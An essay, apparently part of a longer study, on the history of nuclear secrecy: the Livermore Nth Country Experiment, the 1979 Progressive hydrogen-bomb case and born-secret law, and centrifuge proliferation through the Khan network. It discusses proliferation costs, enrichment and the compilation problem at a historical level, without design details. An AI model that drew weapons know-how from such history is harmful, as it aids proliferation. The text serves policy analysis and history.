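W. J. Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, handled the physicists' technical questions. The rules, which Frank (1967) reprinted in his *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, required the bomb to have a "militarily significant yield". The physicists had no figure to aim for and knew only that a few such bombs should significantly affect a small country's foreign relations. They could use any unclassified source as long as they recorded it. They could also ask for calculations and experiments. Livermore's staff then played the small country's own technicians, using only published methods and volunteering nothing, even if the physicists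 were on the wrong track.

The physicists and the supervising committee communicated only in writing. The committee's members knew how to design a bomb and might have revealed in conversation which ideas were right. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) wrote in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that the committee wanted to avoid "such well known security leaks as raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Writing also left a record of any hints the committee might have given.

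The physicists worked inside the laboratory, with security clearances, because anything they invented would be secret from the moment it existed. Working there exposed them to other secrets, so they kept a list of everything they might have picked up by accident. Dobson once cut off a colleague who started telling him about thermonuclear weapons. Another time, someone distributed notices for a seminar before the laboratory had declassified them, and a secretary hurried to collect them. The physicists concluded from this that the isotope named in the notices mattered to the laboratory, much as Soviet readers had learned from the sentence missing from the Smyth Report.

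Dobson said that none of these conversations would have counted as a leak if the speaker had known nothing about weapons. He paid attention because he knew who was talking. This makes it harder to review documents for sensitive content, because the words alone may look harmless.

### The design

They chose to design a plutonium implosion bomb, the more difficult of the two wartime types, partly because the challenge appealed to them. By their own account, they could have submitted a design much sooner if they had chosen a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, pointed out in a critique that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

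The three had a first complete design in December 1965 and submitted the final one in September 1966. They had constantly underestimated how long the work would take. In April 1967 the laboratory put the design through a hypothetical test and held a small party, where it welcomed them to the club with a cake.

The experiment took three person-years. The physicists thought that writing their final report had taken half a person-year, while Frank later estimated that reports and other documentation took almost half of the total. A country in a hurry could have saved some of the time spent on writing, but probably not all of it, because the physicists found that writing the report improved their understanding.

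It is not certain that the bomb would have worked. Dobson told journalists decades later that Frank had said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, warns against relying on this recollection. He found nothing in the released parts of the summary report to suggest that anyone except the three physicists expected the design to work as planned. According to the surviving fragments of Eby and Germain's critique, Livermore's own calculations, which used computer programs the physicists did not have, differed from two of their numbers, and confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

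Wellerstein reads the summary report correctly, but documents released later make the laboratory's view clearer. In the 1968 briefing that Dobson and colleagues transcribe, Frank told officials that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded, and that both facts were unclassified. A State Department announcement, now published by the National Security Archive, also called the design workable, but its author had heard Livermore's briefing, so it is not independent confirmation. The technical evidence is still secret.

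The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, so a bomb of a few kilotons would fit both Frank's remark and Wellerstein's guess. Neighbouring countries would still have had to take such a bomb seriously, even if its yield disappointed its designers.

### The price of plutonium

C. R. Henry, another contributor to the summary report, estimated that a small country would need a 200-megawatt reactor to make the plutonium, and plants to process the uranium and plutonium. These would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, including fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. A separate complex to make five to ten weapons a year would need about 400 staff.

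Design cost far less than the plutonium plant. If each physicist cost $30,000 a year, an invented but generous figure for the 1960s, three person-years would cost $90,000, or 0.15% of the plant's price. This leaves out computers and support staff, but even ten times that amount would be less than a tenth of the plant's annual running costs. The Manhattan Project also spent much less on design than on its production plants.

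Henry did not estimate how long the plants would take to build, but he expected plutonium production to be the "pacing process", so that the weapon factory would usually need only one shift a day. In the simple timing model of the first section, a country that needed four years for its reactor and processing plants would have gained no time by stealing the design, because its own physicists could have repeated the Livermore effort at the same leisurely pace and finished before the plants were ready. The stolen design might still have given it some confidence.

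By the mid-1960s, the physical bottleneck was a bigger obstacle than secrecy, at least for a basic fission bomb, although officials had credited secrecy. *Restricting Dangerous Research* counts an implosion schematic among the secrets with few substitutes. That was fair in 1945, but twenty years later three beginners had produced a substitute on paper, working mostly part-time.

Bomb material was becoming easier to obtain. Henry based his estimate partly on prices in a trade magazine, which listed power and test reactors in Japan, West Germany and Pakistan at $20 million to $60 million each, without fuel plants. A government could buy a reactor for electricity and get plutonium as well, although the seller would know about it. Centrifuge enrichment later offered a cheaper way to make bomb material.

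Neither secrecy nor material fully explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) counts nine, well short of the 15 or 20 that Kennedy warned of. Japan and West Germany had good physicists and were buying reactors, but neither built a bomb. Frank had explicitly set politics aside, including the treaties against testing and proliferation.

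### Fission and fusion

The physicists thought their fission bomb was "credible without a test", but they could see no way to design a credible thermonuclear bomb without testing. In a thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb sets off nuclear fusion.

If they were right, a hydrogen bomb was much harder to design from published sources alone. A country would first have to make enough fissile material for test devices, then set them off where other countries could detect the explosions. As in Quist's example of counting neutrons, a lack of material would slow design as well as production.

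They cautioned that their opinion of thermonuclear design closely resembled their opinion of fission design in the first year and a half, before the calculations of 1966 took them to what they called a completely new level of understanding. Further study might have changed their minds again. They also found China's rapid progress unsurprising and predicted that it might test a thermonuclear device within about a year. China did so in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic test. The need for tests may have kept the hydrogen bomb out of reach of a few people working from published sources, but it did not hold back a determined government for long.

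### What the physicists had to work with

When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. Livermore hired selectively, chose its postdoctoral researchers by stricter standards still, and judged these three to be in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. This limits the result less than it may seem to, because a government would need only a few people like them, a quarter of all American physics PhDs is a large group, and many foreign students trained at the same universities.

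The physicists in the experiment already knew that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists at Los Alamos. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, cites General Groves's 1945 testimony that "the big secret" was that the bomb went off, and that the world's physicists learned more from this than they could have from anything else. Every country that has tried to build a bomb since then has had the same advantage, but the experiment gives little evidence of how soon a rival working on its own in 1942 would have succeeded.

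They could also read what other scientists had published since 1945 on shock waves, explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. According to Nautilus, Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which spread civilian nuclear technology, had supplied a great deal of this material. No single author needed to reveal how to build a bomb, because three readers who knew what they were looking for could combine results that reviewers had released separately. A reviewer in the 1950s would have found it very hard to foresee which combinations mattered.

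The Department of Energy has deleted the bibliography and all discussion of the physicists' unclassified sources from the released reports. The physicists have told journalists about a few of these sources, but outsiders can't reconstruct the whole list. The secrecy has some justification, because a list of the useful publications would save a new designer much searching.

The deletions make the experiment harder to interpret, however. The summary report has a section headed "A possible security leak in the literature", but its contents are blank. If the physicists relied heavily on something the government had published by mistake, the experiment partly measured the effect of that leak rather than how easily outsiders could work out the design for themselves. Nobody without a clearance can tell how much any leak mattered.

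Livermore's computers and technicians also helped the physicists. The technicians used only published methods, but they were experienced and could be trusted to calculate correctly. A small country's own staff might have made mistakes that took months to find. But Frank thought the physicists suffered from having no larger group in which to discuss and defend their ideas. They also wasted time on the wording of requests and postponed some because they did not want to look foolish. A real project would not have had these problems.

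### Skills that documents leave out

More seriously, the experiment did not require the physicists to make anything. Under its rules, they assumed that any material could be fabricated in any shape, so the result does not contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge.

Their main evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), which reprints the argument. Some purified plutonium, but many worked on metals, explosives and electronics, where the physicists had expected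 routine engineering. The theorists got much of their intuitive grasp of implosion from conversations with a visiting British expert on fluid motion.

Oppenheimer's estimate for the theory looks reasonable given the Livermore result. The mistake was to think that theory was most of the work. The rules of the experiment excluded much of the other work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore and found that computers had not replaced judgement. The programs had up to a million lines, but the designers described them as approximations that needed checking against nuclear tests, and considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield was within 25% of it. Dennis adds that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold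 War. This makes the postdocs' confidence in an untested bomb look rash, as Eby and Germain thought.

Livermore's early history gives the argument some support. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, and their first two tests in the 1950s still failed. But Dennis acknowledges that they were deliberately trying designs and materials very different from those of Los Alamos. The failures show that inexperienced designers get novel weapons wrong, which is weaker evidence about a country that wants only a simple copy.

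MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly conceded in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent. Most of their evidence about judgement comes from designers of advanced weapons, who need to predict yield accurately. A government that only wants its neighbours to believe it has a bomb can accept much more uncertainty. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but probably does not stop it.

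If the need for this kind of skill is a real barrier, it makes the bomb harder for other countries to build whether or not the government classifies documents. Frank came close to saying so in 1968, when he contrasted the popular belief in a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper with most technical people's view that understanding is much harder to transfer. The skill can still spread when engineers change employers. Dennis gives the example of Iran, which appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators.

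## The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb article, 1979

The Livermore physicists who designed a fission bomb from published sources saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without tests. In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, prepared to explain how the hydrogen bomb works, and the government went to court to stop it. Reviewers should be able to recognise sensitive content in this field if they can in any, because American law defines nuclear secrets by their subject. The article's title, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", also named the subject.

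### Secret from birth

American officials normally have to do something to make information secret. An authorised person decides that its release would harm national security and classifies it. The government can do this only to information that it owns, produces or controls. A Defense Department rule reprinted in *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?* barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified material, unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in the result. (Patents had their own secrecy law.)

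The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The 1954 Act, which the federal judge quoted in his ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), kept the same three subjects and added the word "design". Both Acts exempted data that officials had decided to release. All other data on these subjects is secret from the moment it exists, even a calculation that a private citizen does at home.

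*AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, discusses whether these rules might also cover AI models. It gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and says that the government classified his work. Anyone who passes on such data can be fined or imprisoned if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law. The government does not have to show that anyone had classified the information or that it had leaked, as Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column on the *Progressive* case.

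Read literally, the definition would cover much of an ordinary textbook on nuclear engineering. Officials therefore rely on classification guides, usually written by small committees of specialists, which list what is secret and what people may discuss. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein described a classification guide for laser fusion drawn up by physicists from universities and national laboratories. They wanted to let the science develop openly but hold back some implications for weapons. Wellerstein thinks that about three people drafted the Restricted Data clause itself.

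Reviewers disagree even with a guide. Wellerstein once asked for a classification guide and received two copies that different people had censored. They had deleted slightly different passages, so he could sometimes recover the full text by combining the copies. If two reviewers independently remove 95% of the sensitive passages, a reader with both copies sees nearly 10% of them instead of 5%. In Wellerstein's experience, the recovered passages were mostly dull technical details. He also found officials poor at telling real secrets from facts on Wikipedia, because few had ever looked at what outsiders knew.

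### Howard Morland's article

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned him in 1978 to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons production. He and his editors hoped that demystifying the weapons would encourage public debate and help disarmament. Over six months he read public sources, visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees, with the Department of Energy's permission.

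A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had challenged his graduate students for years to produce a workable design for a hydrogen bomb. None had succeeded. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the department. On 27 February 1979, the editors also sent the department a copy and asked officials to check its accuracy.

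Two days later, the department's general counsel telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data. An official offered to help rewrite the secret parts so that the rest could appear. The editors decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued on 8 March. Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, an order barring publication until the court reached a final judgment.

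Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the American bomb, swore for the government that the article described essential features of the hydrogen bomb that the public literature did not reveal. In 1950, *Scientific American* had burned 3,000 copies of an issue because officials objected to Bethe's own article on the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Theodore Postol swore for the magazine that any competent physicist could work out the same information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, became the defence's star witness, according to Morland's introduction to *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*.

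Bethe and Kidder both had the background to understand the article, but they could not settle whether its contents were still secret. A reviewer therefore needs to know about both the weapon and everything already in print. Kidder also had a reason to want the subject opened up, because he had campaigned for years to declassify one of the ideas involved, which mattered to civilian fusion research.

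A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, found two Livermore reports from the 1950s on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. They contained detailed information on thermonuclear weapons, and the government said it had declassified them by accident. The magazine's lawyers asked the judge to lift the injunction. He refused in June, ruling that such an error did not put the reports in the public domain. Officials classified his ruling and would not let the defendants read it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

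The department's ability to identify secret material varied from document to document. It took two days to recognise an article with "H-Bomb Secret" in its title, which the editors had sent to it. Its reviewers had already released two official reports on the same subject, written by the laboratory that designed the weapons. They also classified some of the questions about plutonium production that a congressman had submitted on Morland's behalf. The subject is easy to recognise, but defining secrets by subject gives reviewers so much material that they sometimes classify too little and sometimes too much.

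### The compilation problem

The government conceded that some of Morland's information was already public, but argued that it could still classify public information if a writer combined it in a way that caused grave harm. It said the danger lay in presenting concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This is the compilation problem, in which officials treat a combination as secret even though each part may be public.

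An article made up only of public statements can still help its reader design a weapon. Suppose the public literature offers two plausible answers to each of ten questions about the weapon. There are 1,024 ways to combine them, and perhaps only one works. An article that gives the right ten answers contains no new statement, yet it saves its reader from considering the other 1,023 combinations. A good physicist could rule out most of these by calculation, so the real saving would be smaller, but not zero. Warren similarly found that public sources suggested several possible designs, and that none of them correctly described the American one. He also credited Morland with the skill to ask the right questions and discard what was irrelevant.

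But reviewers can hardly foresee which pieces a reader will combine, as the Livermore experiment had already suggested. A guide that lists secret statements can't also list every harmful combination of harmless ones, because a hundred public statements make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Officials can recognise a finished compilation, as the Department of Energy did, but by then the pieces are public and another patient reader can repeat the work.

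Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, did much the same. In August 1979 he wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy explaining what he had worked out from public sources. He had not seen Morland's article, and the design in his letter was not as good as Morland's. The department declared the letter classified and obtained an order stopping a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. Another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September.

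The government then dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on 1 October 1979, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

The work of Morland and Hansen does not clearly show that outsiders can rediscover the hydrogen bomb without inside help. Morland had interviewed people in the weapons programme, who may have given him hints by accident or on purpose, and Hansen accused several government scientists of revealing secrets. Rathjens' students, who presumably had less help of this kind, had failed. The two amateurs seem to have benefited from many small leaks over a long period, each too minor for anyone to stop.

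### Confirmation by lawsuit

The Department of Energy has a policy of neither confirming nor denying what people publish about classified subjects. *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?* explains that any comment could make speculation more credible. The lawsuit was itself a very public comment, because to get the injunction the government had to persuade a judge that an economics graduate's description of the hydrogen bomb was substantially correct.

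How much an outsider learns from a lawsuit depends on how selectively the government sues. Suppose a foreign physicist thinks there is a 10% chance that an amateur's article is correct. Suppose also that the government would sue over 90% of correct articles and 5% of incorrect ones. Once it sues, the physicist should put the chance at about 67%. If the government sued over every article on the subject, the physicist would learn nothing from a lawsuit about whether an article was correct, but judges would have to suppress many harmless, incorrect articles.

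In April 1979, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, where Postol worked, wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's sworn statements had tacitly confirmed Morland's account, and that nobody could have got this confirmation from unclassified sources. The department classified their letter too, but seven newspapers published it. Hansen had meanwhile realised that the department's classification decisions could be used to check designs. He ran a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, and the winner would be the first person whose design the department classified.

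The lawsuit even helped Morland make the article more accurate. A month after publication, he printed corrections based partly on Hansen's letter and on one of the Livermore reports that had come up during the case. If the government had said nothing in March, readers would have had a less accurate article by an unknown journalist and no official reason to believe it. This was harder to see at the time, because the injunction might have held and kept the article secret, and official confirmation would then have mattered much less to people who could not read the text.

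Prosecutors may also have to reveal secrets in a criminal trial to prove that a defendant disclosed them. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, another chapter of Quist's handbook, reports that the government declassified some Restricted Data to prosecute Ethel and Julius Rosenberg in 1951, and more for the trial of George John Gessner in 1964.

The department handled a later case more quietly. In 2015 it asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to his history of the hydrogen bomb, but did not try to compel him or block the book. He published it anyway. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), a *New York Times* report on the dispute promptly made the book the best-selling physics title on Amazon.

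### What the courts left undecided

A court order against publication is called a prior restraint. American judges presume that these orders are unconstitutional, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that the government might still be able to block publication of such things as troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.

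Warren held that Morland's article met this standard. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and which he thought threatened the government mainly with embarrassment. Congress had also passed a specific law on nuclear data. His main argument was what he called the disparity of risk. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could restore that freedom, while wrongly allowing publication might help to bring about a thermonuclear war, which nobody could undo.

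This is a reasonable way to weigh a decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "immediate". By the judge's own account, a country would still need a large industry and skilled scientists, and the article "could possibly" help it move faster. Any harm would come years later, and only after several governments had made further decisions. The argument from disparity would also justify suppressing almost any publication for which someone can describe a route to catastrophe, however unlikely, unless the judge asks how probable that route is, and this judge did not give even a rough figure.

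The judge himself seems to have been uneasy. He offered to have five mediators try to settle the dispute before he issued the injunction, and remarked that wise and patriotic people had reached opposite conclusions. Zhang and Henderson criticise another step in the ruling. The law required the publishers to have had reason to believe the information would cause injury, and they think the judge simply assumed this once he had found the information potentially harmful.

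No higher court ever reviewed the ruling. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of possible restrictions on AI, describe the case as the only one in which a court squarely addressed born secrets. The ruling does not bind other courts, and because it was preliminary, it did not finally decide even this dispute. The Supreme Court has never said whether the government may suppress information that a private person worked out without access to secrets. It has also never ruled on the government's argument on appeal that the First Amendment does not protect technical data at all. Courts took up a related question in the 1990s, when cryptographers argued that source code is speech.

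### Other routes to the hydrogen bomb

*Restricting Dangerous Research* cites the design by Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam as a secret with few substitutes. Four other countries had hydrogen bombs by the time of the lawsuit, so their histories are a better test of that claim than Morland's article.

| Country | First fission test | First full thermonuclear test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
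| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

Two of these dates depend on how a hydrogen bomb is defined. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion but used a different and more limited design. Newspapers called it a hydrogen bomb, and American scientists could not correct them because of secrecy. Britain's first attempt at a thermonuclear weapon, in May 1957, gave a disappointing yield.

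Espionage explains less about the Soviet hydrogen bomb than about the Soviet fission bomb. Fuchs told the Soviet Union about early American work on a hydrogen bomb, but Ulam showed in 1950 that the leading idea of those years would not work. Ulam and Teller found the successful design in early 1951, a year after Fuchs's arrest. Historians still argue over whether something in his material helped Soviet physicists later. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet designers, recalled that he and several colleagues reached the decisive idea at about the same time in 1954.

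Fallout was another possible source. A thermonuclear test scatters radioactive debris around the world, and classification cannot stop a skilled laboratory in another country from learning something about the device from it. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in 1990 that debris from the American test of 1952 had given the Soviet Union an important clue. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, denied it and said that Soviet scientists could not yet do the necessary analysis. Sakharov's account supports the denial. He and a colleague collected fresh snow after the American test to look for traces of it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

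British scientists also studied debris from foreign tests. The 1946 Act had cut them off from American weapons research, and the historian Lorna Arnold credits them with working out most of their design themselves. According to Chinese accounts, a group led by the physicist Yu Min also found a workable approach on its own, in 1965, though outsiders can do little to check this.

The French case is closest to Morland's. According to Pierre Billaud, who worked on the French weapon, the physicist Michel Carayol had the central idea in the spring of 1967, but his colleagues did not see its importance. That autumn a British weapons scientist, William Cook, let a French attaché know that it was the right approach. France tested a hydrogen bomb less than a year later. The French already had the idea and mainly needed confirmation that it was right, which a public lawsuit can give to every country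 at once.

France also lacked highly enriched uranium, which its plant at Pierrelatte began producing only in 1967, so an earlier hint might not have brought the test forward very much. China already had an enrichment plant when it tested its first bomb, which may be one reason it developed a hydrogen bomb so quickly. Knowledge is more likely to be the bottleneck for a country that already has such a plant, so secrecy about the hydrogen bomb may have caused a longer delay than secrecy about the fission bomb.

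A government that fails to find the secret can also settle for a different weapon. In 1957 Britain tested a fission bomb with a yield of about 700 kilotons, nearly fifty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, partly in case its hydrogen bomb failed. The fission bomb would have destroyed a city as thoroughly as a hydrogen bomb, though it used a great deal of scarce material.

The Teller-Ulam design was thus a valuable shortcut, but determined governments built hydrogen bombs without being given it. Warren drew the opposite conclusion because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. He should have compared those five with the six countries that had openly tested a nuclear explosive of any kind by 1979. The sixth, India, had done so just five years earlier. Most of the world's governments had no hydrogen bomb because they had no fission bomb to set it off,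 and many of them did not want one.

The years since publication suggest the same. Only India, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2016 and 2017, have since claimed to test a hydrogen bomb, and many experts doubt the Indian claim and the first North Korean one. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that access to written information rarely explains why countries succeed or fail in getting nuclear weapons, and that politics, cost, treaties and sabotage usually explain more. He accepts that secrecy might give diplomats time to work, even if it causes only a modest delay, but he thinks evidence that it has done so is hard to find.

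## The gas centrifuge, from the 1950s to the Khan network

In the 1950s, scientists in the Soviet Union found a much cheaper way to enrich uranium, the gas centrifuge, which began to ease the physical bottleneck for nuclear weapons. The United States later tried to keep the method secret.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and bomb designers usually want around 90%. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions. An enrichment plant therefore has to separate the two isotopes by a weight difference of about 1%. Each pass separates them only slightly, so the plant must repeat the process many times. Designing and building the rest of a simple uranium bomb is easier. Scientists at Los Alamos were so confident in the Hiroshima design that they never tested it beforehand.

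The largest wartime plant at Oak Ridge used gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers. A gas centrifuge spins the gas instead, so the heavier isotope drifts outwards. According to Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015), the Manhattan Project also tried centrifuges, but Groves stopped the work, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison of the two methods by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from the journal *International Security*. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel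 generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The comparison exaggerates the centrifuge's advantage, because Oak Ridge was supplying an arsenal. But Union Carbide, which managed Oak Ridge's laboratory, also found a large difference in 1960, when it estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts and a diffusion plant hundreds or perhaps thousands.

A plant this small is hard to find. A reactor that makes plutonium gives off a lot of heat, and a diffusion plant needs an enormous power supply. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, warned in 1960 that a centrifuge plant could be "simply housed" and that its operation would not readily give it away. A government could also build one openly, because the same machines can enrich uranium for power stations.

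American policy unintentionally made centrifuges more attractive. Kemp explains in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 volume on nuclear proliferation, that the United States and others promoted reactors that were poor at making weapons-grade plutonium. These reactors needed enriched uranium, which at first only the major nuclear powers could supply. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity, which gave its customers another reason to want their own enrichment plants.

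### How the design reached the West

At the end of the Second World War, the Soviet army captured German and Austrian scientists and put some of them to work on enrichment. They included Max Steenbeck, a German, and Gernot Zippe, an Austrian. They started from an unsuccessful American design and, with Soviet colleagues, had a very good machine by 1953.

People who knew how the centrifuge worked could now enrich uranium in a much smaller plant, but everyone else still needed one on the scale of Oak Ridge. This knowledge was unusually valuable because it eased the physical bottleneck, much as a better training method can reduce the compute an AI model needs.

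The Soviet Union let the scientists go home in 1956. According to Kemp's chapter, the design reached three countries the following year. American intelligence officers interviewed one of the former prisoners, West Germany hired two of them to build centrifuges, and Dutch designers learned the basic ideas from a former prisoner in a long conversation at a conference. In 1958 the United States brought Zippe to the University of Virginia to reproduce the Soviet machine.

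Between 1958 and 1960 the American government released Zippe's reports to the public, although the AEC considered its own centrifuge research secret. Officials ignored their own guidelines, which would have kept the reports from being released, because they doubted that the Soviet design would amount to much and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work. They recognised what the reports were about but misjudged how valuable the information was.

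Programmes followed in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil between about 1960 and 1979. Most of the governments described their programmes as peaceful, though Kemp thinks many also wanted the ability to make a bomb later. Almost all the programmes based their research on the published reports.

### The agreement of 1960

American officials had refused to let Brazil buy centrifuges before they knew of the Soviet design. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three low-capacity machines from a company in West Germany, which the Western Allies still occupied. The State Department decided that the sale was against American interests, and the occupation authorities blocked it. West Germany delivered the machines a few years later, once it could decide for itself. By 1960 a State Department expert considered them slightly obsolete.

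By then, officials were worried about newer machines. Marshall (1959), the AEC's director of classification, argued in a December letter, *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, for classification because the design could give an "unfriendly nation" a way to enrich uranium with little power. Two months later, Union Carbide estimated how long various countries would need to produce highly enriched uranium. An industrial country such as Sweden would take about five years, and Israel or Brazil about six and a half. Cuba or Egypt, with help from a more advanced country, would take about eight.

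In July 1960 American officials went to Bonn, The Hague and London to propose classifying centrifuge research. During 1960 and 1961 the four governments reached what people later called a gentlemen's agreement to do so. Kleemans, who studies nuclear secrecy in the Netherlands and Norway, notes that those two countries were asking the United States for classified information in 1946, but by 1960 the United States was asking Europeans to classify their own.

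Few of the officials involved expected much from the agreement. German scientists had already published a good deal. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, thought the unpublished know-how might still be worth protecting. When McCone briefed a congressional committee, Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the method could be if the Russians knew it. McCone conceded that controlling it might be almost impossible, but thought it was "worth trying".

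British experts made a better objection, that the open literature was already enough to build inefficient centrifuges that would still produce bomb material. The agreement was mainly meant to cover further developments, which matter most to a company that has to sell reactor fuel at a competitive price. A government that wants a few bombs can put up with slow, wasteful machines. Secrecy could thus protect the technology's commercial value more easily than it could prevent proliferation.

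The negotiations also drew attention to the centrifuge. The West Germans had asked for confidentiality because they thought secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme. In August 1960 a trade publication printed a highly accurate account of the talks, and in October the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page. Anyone could now learn from a newspaper that governments thought centrifuges were worth hiding, whereas Flerov had had to infer the American bomb project from missing journal articles.

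Within a decade, nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes. The United States had meanwhile restricted access to its classified centrifuge research. An AEC task force found that in late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. The new programmes had Zippe's reports, so they did not need a leak from anyone with clearance.

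### Khan and his customers

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment consortium. In 1975 he stole classified centrifuge designs and information about suppliers for Pakistan's weapons programme, and he later took charge of its enrichment work.

Kemp thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. Khan's drawings showed an advanced machine that was hard to make, and they left out important manufacturing specifications. Pakistani engineers had to make so many compromises that their version performed worse than the simple machines other countries had developed alone. Kemp relies partly on statements by a former head of the programme and its chief scientist, who had reasons to play down how much the theft had helped. He also has to guess how fast Pakistan would have progressed without it. But the details are plausible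 and fit the British objection of 1960, since Khan had stolen the sort of advanced design that the agreement protected and that a first bomb did not require.

The information about suppliers may have been more useful than the drawings. Burr says that espionage alone could not have given Pakistan the bomb, and that Khan and his associates secretly bought dual-use equipment abroad. Engineers and companies from several Western countries helped them.

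Khan later used these contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and possibly to China. He also offered it to Iraq and Syria. In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant, and it also got blueprints for a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya renounced its weapons programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

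Governments responded by trying to restrict supply. That year the United Nations Security Council required all member states to control exports of technology used to make weapons of mass destruction, and President George W. Bush proposed limiting which countries could build enrichment plants.

### Kemp's count

Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that these measures addressed the less important route to a centrifuge. He drew on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the research covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

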